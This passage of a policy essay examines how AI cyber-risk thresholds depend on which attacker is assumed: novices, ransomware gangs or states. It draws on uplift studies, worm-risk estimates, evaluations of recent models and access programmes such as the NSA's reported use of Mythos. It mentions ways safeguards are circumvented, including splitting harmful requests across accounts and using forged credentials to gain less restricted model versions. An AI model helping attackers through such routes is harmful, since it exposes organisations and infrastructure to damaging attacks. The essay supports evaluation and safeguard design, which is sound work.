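These inputs are very uncertain. The plausible number of gangs runs from 1 to 40, and the number of attempts per gang from 75 to 500.

Murray and colleagues used two sets of test tasks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Estimators judged what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve a given task and all easier tasks. A simulation then combined their estimates and ranges of uncertainty.

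With the AI of October 2025, the most likely harm in this scenario was about $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With a model that could solve every task in both sets, it was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. (Neither figure is directly comparable with the $102 million, which comes from multiplying single estimates without a simulation.)

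These simulated figures came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model playing the roles of five security specialists. Nine human experts, out of 43 invited, also made estimates for this scenario. They expected a much larger increase in harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. The model's estimates of the chances of success were fairly close to theirs, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

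For the other eight scenarios, only the language model estimated the effect of AI, although one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Any comparison between classes of attacker therefore depends on the language model's judgement. Murray and colleagues did not find that AI consistently helped weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, and they advise against using their numbers for decisions.

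The fall in harm from top-level espionage is particularly weak evidence because part of the fall comes from the method. The language model predicted that the AI of 2025 would hinder such skilled attackers, but it also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

The scenario for major electricity companies suggests that AI's help to state attackers could increase quickly. According to the language model, the AI of 2025 could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but a model able to solve the hardest test tasks probably could. The models that took over AISI's well-protected test network in 2026 are probably closer to that level than to the AI of 2025.

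The study can't show whether novices could cause a catastrophe, because Murray and colleagues excluded amateur attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic. They also explain that such attacks would be hard to include, because if no amateurs attack uranium plants today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. Researchers would have to guess how many amateurs would try once AI made it possible.

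The method also handles extreme events poorly. Estimators gave a figure for typical damage with a range around it, but a few enormous attacks could account for much of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling those attacks separately. They add that decision-makers might prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a certain amount.

### Thresholds stated as probabilities

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed basing cyber thresholds on the chance of a specified harm. A company would act once that chance became too high. Under most current frameworks, a model either has a dangerous capability or does not, so a company may treat a model that falls just short as safe.

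Jackson and colleagues would calculate this chance with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. Analysts can estimate these probabilities from test results, incident data and expert opinion, and update them when new evidence arrives.

Here is a very small example with invented numbers. Suppose that the chance of a $10 billion attack in a given year is 15% if criminal gangs can use AI to write top-quality exploits, and 5% if they can't. An evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model gives them this ability. The overall chance of such an attack is then:

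0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7%

If further tests raise the evaluator's estimate from 20% to 60%, the overall chance rises to 11%. A company with a limit of 10% would then have to act, even though it still isn't sure that the model has the ability.

A network of this kind could include novices, gangs and states, each with its own probabilities. This would address one of Jackson and colleagues' criticisms of existing thresholds, that they often don't specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model.

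Reliable probabilities are hard to find. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with phishing, which is common and well documented. They note that analysts have also used Bayesian networks for rare disasters, including ship collisions and chains of accidents in industrial plants. But they warn that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce and that security companies may exaggerate threats to increase demand. Analysts also can't use a network to determine how much risk is acceptable, which Jackson and colleagues call "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

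### Who has caused extreme damage

A state carried out what was probably the costliest cyberattack in history. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but destroyed its victims' data. They aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck.

In Transformer's 2025 article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage. That is about as much harm as the ransomware gangs in Murray and colleagues' example would cause in a century. Halstead says other very large attacks have usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and he doesn't consider even NotPetya's damage world-changing.

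NotPetya was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Most attackers need more time or staff to attack more victims, but a worm can keep spreading without further work from the attacker. A worm can therefore do damage far out of proportion to the attacker's resources.

In 1988, one person, a Cornell University graduate student named Robert Morris, released a worm that infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. He said he had not meant to cause damage, but a design mistake made the worm copy itself far too often, which slowed or stopped the computers. Morris had few resources, but he was a skilled programmer, so his worm is poor evidence of what novices can do. The network was also small and poorly secured, and little of the economy depended on it.

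Attackers don't always have to develop the hardest parts of a worm themselves. NotPetya used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and hackers had leaked. WannaCry, a worm that the US and Britain blamed on North Korea, had used the same exploit a few weeks earlier. A capable enough AI model could become another source of such exploits.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* identifies "elite exploits" as the main bottleneck for worms like NotPetya. These exploits work against widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and spread without anyone clicking on anything. GovAI estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop them, the extra damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year.

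GovAI also surveyed security experts and skilled forecasters about 2026. When they assumed this ability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm attack roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The pilot survey was small, and GovAI describes all the estimates as highly uncertain. But it suggests that if AI removed one bottleneck, mid-level attackers could cause a disaster as large as NotPetya without a state's staff or budget.

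The December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russia, is better evidence of what states are willing to try, because Poland is a NATO country that was not at war with Russia. The attack did not cause a blackout, and a blackout would probably have cost much less than NotPetya unless it had lasted a long time.

### Motive and restraint

A state that could cause a catastrophe may choose not to. In Murray and colleagues' two scenarios for electricity companies, the state gains access in advance and waits for an international crisis. In the larger scenario, it then cuts power to about a million customers, aiming to cause billions of dollars in losses without doing so much damage that retaliation is certain. Their examples of such groups include Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that US agencies say has kept long-term access to American infrastructure.

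If states are holding access to computer systems in reserve, records of past attacks will understate the danger. For example, if a war has a 2% chance of starting in any year, and a state would then use its hidden access to cause $500 billion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. An analyst who looked only at peaceful years would count none of that harm. AI could increase the danger by helping the state get into more systems, and the public might not notice until the war began.

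Restraint can also fail. Fear of retaliation did not prevent the attack on Poland, and NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine, whether or not its makers intended it to. A government already under heavy sanctions has less to lose from new ones. Deterrence requires the victim to know who attacked, and a state that uses the same AI agents as criminals could more easily pass its attack off as theirs.

Criminals usually want money, and a disaster attracts police attention without necessarily earning them more. In May 2021, ransomware from a group called DarkSide led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, a major source of fuel for the US East Coast, to shut it down for several days. DarkSide said afterwards that it wanted to make money, not create problems for society. Some of the experts in Murray and colleagues' study doubted that gangs would attack as often as AI allowed, because doing so could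 draw attention. Others thought AI might lead to nastier extortion, such as threats to harm hospital patients.

The profit motive makes GovAI's scenario less likely, because a worm that only destroys data earns its makers nothing. GovAI therefore treats willingness to attack separately from ability. Among attackers skilled enough to use an elite exploit, those with political aims or a grudge may be more likely than established gangs to release such a worm.

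Novices may have less reason for restraint than states or gangs, but they currently lack the means to do lasting damage. To cripple an organisation for weeks, an attacker usually has to avoid detection, reach the most important systems and destroy the backups. If the attacker fails to do this, many victims can restore their data and carry on.

Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000 from each. If all of them had paid the maximum, the ransoms would have come to $8.5 million, less than a thousandth of the damage from NotPetya. Repairs would have added to the victims' losses, but probably not enough to change the comparison much.

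This limit depends on what models can do. An agent that could find an elite exploit and build a worm around it would give novices the means they lack. A novice could then cause a catastrophe without intending to, since even Morris, who understood his program much better than a novice would, failed to predict how it would behave.

### Many small attacks or one large one

Attacks by novices could together cause a catastrophe even if no single attack would. The Frontier Model Forum left open how to weigh this cumulative harm against the harm from one large attack.

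The case for counting small attacks is that their total cost can be enormous. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* gives a 10% increase in cybercrime due to AI as one possible threshold at which companies should act. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the total is $200 billion, a 10% increase would add $20 billion a year, as much as two NotPetya attacks, even if no single attack stood out.

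But such an increase would be hard to detect. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, reports that median annual losses from cyber incidents have risen about 15-fold in 15 years, or roughly 20% a year. If total losses are growing at a similar rate, a 10% increase due to AI would equal only about six months of ordinary growth.

The case for giving extra weight to large events is that the same losses do more harm when they happen together. Repair specialists can help a thousand companies over a year but not in one afternoon, and a single event could bankrupt an insurer that could pay the same claims over ten years. A long blackout could kill people, and a dollar measure may not count those deaths. Small attacks give defenders time to adapt. In the Transformer article, Schneier expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders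 can fix the flaws they find, but he calls the period before then "kind of scary".

A company that counts only large events must set a threshold for size. According to Jackson and colleagues, xAI defines a catastrophic misuse of AI as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, but most of the other very large attacks Halstead describes would fall below the $1 billion threshold.

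Small attacks can also combine into a large event. Suppose a model finds a flaw in popular accounting software, and within a week 10,000 novices each use it to break into one company and cause $1 million in damage. The total would be $10 billion, and all the victims would need help at once. A rule that counts damage "from one incident" would have to specify whether this is one incident or 10,000.

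A company could avoid choosing between the two approaches by setting one limit on total extra harm and another on the chance of a very large event. In the invented example at the start, the growth in novice attacks adds $9.9 billion of harm a year but hardly changes the frequency of catastrophes. If a model instead doubled the chance that a state's successful attack costs $10 billion, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, states would cause a catastrophe every 10 years instead of every 20. If each catastrophe cost $10 billion, the expected harm would rise by only $500 million a year. Of these two changes, only the growth in novice attacks would exceed a limit of $5 billion on extra annual harm.

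## How the choice of attacker changes testing and safeguards

Once a developer has decided which attackers to worry about, it has to test how much its model would help them. The choice of attacker determines who should use the model in the test, what they should attack, and whether the model's safeguards should be on. It also affects how the developer can respond to the results, because refusals and account bans stop some attackers much more reliably than others.

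### Matching the test to the definition

| Hazard | Who uses the model in the test | Target | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to novices | Untrained people, or an agent with plain instructions | Systems that a beginner could not normally break into | Share of attempts that succeed, with and without the model |
| Help to state-level attackers | Expert teams with their own tools | Hardened systems with people defending them | Time, cost and success, with and without the model |
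| The model's own ability | Nobody | Whatever the threshold describes, such as a "reasonably hardened" network | Whether the model succeeds alone |

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could design a test around a particular attacker. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The template's safety case begins with scenarios that each specify an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then tests the model on tasks that stand in for the attack. The argument holds only if the model does not let the non-expert perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, who is one skill tier higher.

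This rule defines "significant" uplift as enough help to move an attacker up a tier, whereas most frameworks give the term no definite meaning. The rule works less well for states, which are already in the top tier.

Goemans and colleagues would test the easiest scenarios first. If a model can't help with those, they consider it unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. This saves work, but if experts benefit first, a developer that tested only the beginner's scenario could miss that a model already helps professionals.

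The closest thing to a public account of a state-level test is an Associated Press article, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). It reports that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tried the company's Mythos model on highly secure government systems. An unnamed official said the model identified some vulnerabilities within hours. Senator Mark Warner had earlier told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, but the official said that finding flaws that quickly did not mean the model could exploit them that quickly.

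The two accounts would lead to different verdicts under a definition that requires a successful attack on a hardened target. Neither account is enough to measure the model's uplift, because neither man said how long the agencies' own experts would have needed without it.

Tests of the model alone need no comparison group, but an evaluator who records only complete attacks can miss much of what a model can do. In *Offense at Scale*, Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities, criticises early tests for an "autonomy-first bias". A model that completes six steps of a seven-step attack scores zero, even though a person could do the seventh. Irregular recommends measuring progress on the steps that usually hold attackers up. It worries that making these steps easier will end "attacker scarcity", the shortage of experts that has protected many small organisations.

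The evaluator must also decide which version of the model to test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test before adding safeguards, again afterwards, and once more close to release. The first test is relevant to attacks by a state that has stolen the model, and the last to attacks by a novice with an ordinary account. A company that published only the last result would therefore reveal very little about what a state could do.

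### Google DeepMind's cost method

In 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring the steps of an attack instead of the whole attack. Evaluators would find the steps that take the most work and money, then test whether AI reduces that work or spending. The researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the days of work and the direct spending needed to repeat each stage of 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. These included NotPetya, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020.

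Every estimate assumed the same attacker, a Google security expert of median skill working without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools | 9 | 36% |
| Studying the target | 7 | 19% |
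| Achieving the final aim | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the tools | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the foothold remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Installing the foothold | 2 | 3% |

These shares are rough, since only one or two experts priced each attack. A single case can also change them a lot. Without SolarWinds, the share for achieving the final aim falls from 18% to 11%.

An evaluator would then give the model tasks from the expensive stages and record how much time it saves, how often it succeeds, and how much expertise its user still needs. Combining the results across many attacks would give a "cost differential score". Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on the tasks and published its success rates, but no dollar figure for what it would save an attacker.

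The score would depend on whose costs the evaluator used. On the averages above, a model that halved the cost of preparing tools would save Google's median expert 18% of the cost of an attack. A state that already owned suitable tools might spend only 4 (an invented figure) where the expert spends 36. Its total would be 68 instead of 100, and the same model would save it 2, or 3%. Studying the target would take up 28% of the state's costs, compared with 19% of the expert's, so an evaluator interested in states should test that stage first.

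How much a model cuts the cost of an attack also depends on the price of the attacker's labour. A hypothetical attack might need 50 days of work and $10,000 of equipment. At a Google salary of about $2,000 a day, the labour costs $100,000, and a model that halved the work would cut the total cost by 45%. For a criminal whose time is worth $100 a day, the labour costs only $5,000, and the same model would cut the total by 17%. The criminal might still value the saved time more than the money, because 25 days are enough for another attack with the model's help.

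The method, like a tenfold cost threshold, doesn't suit novices, who have no starting cost to compare against, but it could be adapted to states. Rodriguez and colleagues also asked their experts for the least that a sophisticated adversary would need at each stage, although their published averages don't show these estimates separately. An evaluator could calculate one score for the median expert and another for that adversary, and the difference would show how much the choice of attacker affects the score.

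### One model, three verdicts

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold, but acted as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that, in an outside test, the model was good at well-defined tasks, such as explaining a vulnerability or spotting a badly configured system. It was weaker at long plans, at adapting to a changing scenario and at reasoning about how to avoid detection. It completed none of the scenarios in the CyScenarioBench test. Irregular judged that the model would particularly help moderately skilled users, and would help highly skilled ones with narrow tasks.

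| Definition | Published evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-neutral: the model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations (OpenAI's High level) | Strong on individual tasks, but no complete scenarios | Possibly met; OpenAI acted as if it were |
| Novice: a low-skilled person gets meaningful help to find and exploit major flaws (part of Microsoft's critical level) | No trial with novices | Not shown |
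| Expert: a well-resourced expert can use new and effective strategies against hardened targets (the other part of Microsoft's critical level) | Help with narrow tasks; weak at avoiding detection | Probably not met |

The verdict for novices is the least certain. A beginner who asked GPT-5.3-Codex to carry out a whole attack would probably have got stuck, because the model could not complete the longer scenarios alone. But RAND's follow-up study found that other models, working as agents, could solve shorter challenges from plain instructions, and GPT-5.3-Codex might have too. The verdict depends on whether such challenges involve "major" flaws.

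The expert verdict would change if the definition counted how much work attackers can do in a given time. Help with a few narrow tasks could save a professional team a great deal of time, but neither OpenAI nor Irregular reported how many hours. Amazon's definition is based on a moderately skilled user, who comes closest to the group Irregular thought would benefit most. But it also requires that user to discover valuable new vulnerabilities, which Irregular's summary doesn't show.

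Part of the disagreement comes from the burden of proof, which can change a verdict as much as the choice of attacker does. OpenAI treated its threshold as met because it could not show otherwise. A developer that applied the same caution to the novice definition would have to treat that as met too, because nobody had tested novices.

Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, is a much clearer case. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, Anthropic said the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and could enable non-experts to create sophisticated attacks. Those capabilities would meet the novice definition and OpenAI's High level, and an expert using the model would have a good chance of meeting the third definition. The choice of attacker matters most for models near the boundary,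 and these two releases were only two months apart. If models keep improving at that rate, a developer's models may meet one definition but not another for only a few months.

### Which attackers safeguards can reach

Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's list of safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex: safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement that draws on intelligence about attackers. Each works better against some attackers than others.

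Refusals and account bans hinder novices most. An attacker can split a harmful request across several accounts, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but splitting it requires some understanding of the attack. Skilled groups can also replace a banned account more easily.

Because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things, OpenAI also checks who is asking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, and that in April OpenAI began expanding it to thousands of verified people and hundreds of teams. Those approved for the highest tier could use a version of the model that refuses fewer security tasks.

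OpenAI illustrates the effect with an example in which a user asks GPT-5.5 to demonstrate an attack on a publicly known flaw. By default, the model declines or offers tools for detecting and repairing the flaw instead. If the user is verified, it produces a working attack.

The programme keeps this help from anonymous beginners, but it is less certain to exclude a criminal with a real job in security or a spy working through a front company. The Forum warns that people can fabricate credentials or change employers, and that legitimate organisations can contain insiders who misuse their access. If 5,000 people passed the checks and one in 1,000 had bad intentions (both figures are invented), five people, probably skilled, would have the less restricted model. To measure that risk, OpenAI would have to test how much the less restricted model helps experts, because a trial of novices using the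 ordinary model would not measure this.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview much more tightly, giving it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) puts the number at about 40. By June, Anthropic had expanded access to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*.

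A novice can't get round a release like this by rewording a request, but a foreign intelligence service might still get in through one of the participants. Each new participant gives it another chance. If every organisation had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of losing control of its access in a year, the chance of at least one losing control would be about 33% with 40 organisations and 78% with 150. But a smaller programme leaves more defenders without the model. The Forum points out that small organisations may lack the staff to meet strict entry requirements, and these often have the weakest defences.

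Access rules cannot stop a state from using a model it builds itself. In August 2026, US experts estimated that China was six months or less behind in the most advanced models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. That month the US government told leading developers that it would review their new models for dangerous abilities, but it exempted open models, including many Chinese ones. An executive whose company attended the briefings said the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous.

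Restricting an American model might keep similar abilities from China for about six months. States without a strong AI industry might have to wait until an open model of similar ability is released. Either delay is useful only if software makers and their customers use it to fix flaws.

Governments can also restrict access by nationality. In June the US government barred foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who had developed the models, from using Anthropic's newest models. It lifted the ban two weeks later. The ban applied equally to allied defenders and hostile states, and it did nothing to prevent theft of the models.

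### Whether to count only the attackers a developer can stop

A developer could use these differences to defend a threshold based on novices. The developer could argue that thresholds exist to trigger safeguards, so they should describe the people whom safeguards can stop. On this view, counting help to states would only raise alarms the company could not act on.

The invented figures below show why this is tempting, and also what is wrong with it.

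| | Novices | States |
|---|---|---|
| Extra harm per year without safeguards | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Share that refusals and bans prevent | 80% | 10% |
| Harm prevented | $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Harm that remains | $0.2 billion | $4.5 billion |

Refusals and bans do more good against novices in this example, although states are the larger danger. A company that counted only novices would be confusing the size of the hazard with its ability to reduce it. It would conclude that its safeguards had reduced the hazard to $0.2 billion and might release the model, even though $4.7 billion in harm would remain.

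That power isn't fixed, either. Refusals do little against states, but a company can protect the model better against theft, limit who receives it, or delay its release until others have repaired the flaws it can find. If these measures prevented half of the harm from states, they would save $2.5 billion, which is more than the total harm from novices. A threshold that ignored states would never prompt the company to consider these measures.

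The argument also leads to an odd result when safeguards fail. If somebody published an easy way around every refusal, the company could no longer stop novices, so it would have no reason to count them. The model would then not count as hazardous under the company's definition, even though it had just become more dangerous.

The argument is partly sound, because uplift depends on the baseline of an attacker's existing abilities. If a government already has an equally good model, a new American one adds little to what its hackers can do. The developer should record little uplift for that reason, not because its safeguards can't stop the hackers. A government without such a model would gain more, and the developer should count that gain even if it can't prevent it.

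### When a developer helps its own government

A developer may deliberately supply a state's hackers, although most discussion of state-level attackers assumes that they are hostile to the developer's own country. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government systems and spies on foreign ones, was using Anthropic's Mythos. The Pentagon was trying at the time to cut Anthropic off from military work.

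The NSA was reportedly one of Glasswing's first 40 or so participants. TechRepublic says the agency started with its own systems and then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's. In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about six engineers there to adapt the model and support its use. According to The Decoder, it was unclear whether the engineers were involved in active operations.

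*NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) and several other articles repeat the Financial Times story, so they don't independently confirm it. The New York Times article in August is better support because it cites current and former officials. They said that the NSA was testing Mythos's potential to hack into highly protected foreign networks, and described the agency's permission to use the model as "experimental". The evidence that the NSA has explored offensive uses is therefore fairly good, although the sources are mostly anonymous. It doesn't establish that the agency has used the model to break into a foreign network.

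Several definitions would cover this work if read literally. The NSA's hackers are well-resourced experts and the networks are hardened targets, so the case resembles the expert part of Microsoft's critical level. OpenAI's thresholds don't specify a user, so they would cover the same ability whoever uses it. But crossing a threshold mainly leads a developer to add safeguards against misuse, and a company that sent its own engineers to help presumably doesn't regard the work as misuse. The EU's code refers to "malicious actors", which leaves open who decides whether an agency is malicious. Google DeepMind's measure of expected harm would include the NSA's operations only if the evaluator counted damage to foreign governments.

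In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic held out for two restrictions, on domestic surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Neither would prevent the NSA from hacking a foreign network. The US government's planned reviews have a similar gap, since officials described the cyber dangers as break-ins to classified American systems and to the networks that control nuclear weapons.

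Chinese critics have noticed the double standard. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy, who accuses Western countries of preserving their own ability to attack with AI while denying their targets the means to deter them. The charge is self-serving, and the article omits the Chinese campaign that used Claude in 2025. But Xiao is right that the ability is the same whichever government has it. An evaluator in Beijing who applied a Western company's definition to Mythos would have good reason to call the NSA's access a hazard.

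The case for helping an allied agency is that its rivals will use AI whether or not the agency does. A senior US official who had recently left government told the New York Times that giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". NSA officials argued that flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder to find and repair without the model. A developer may reasonably decide that these benefits outweigh the risk, but it can make that comparison only if its assessment includes the risk.

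Even a developer that fully trusts its government has a reason to count it as an attacker. NotPetya used an exploit that had reportedly leaked from the NSA. If the agency uses a model to produce many more exploits, more of them could leak, and whoever obtains them will not need access to the model.
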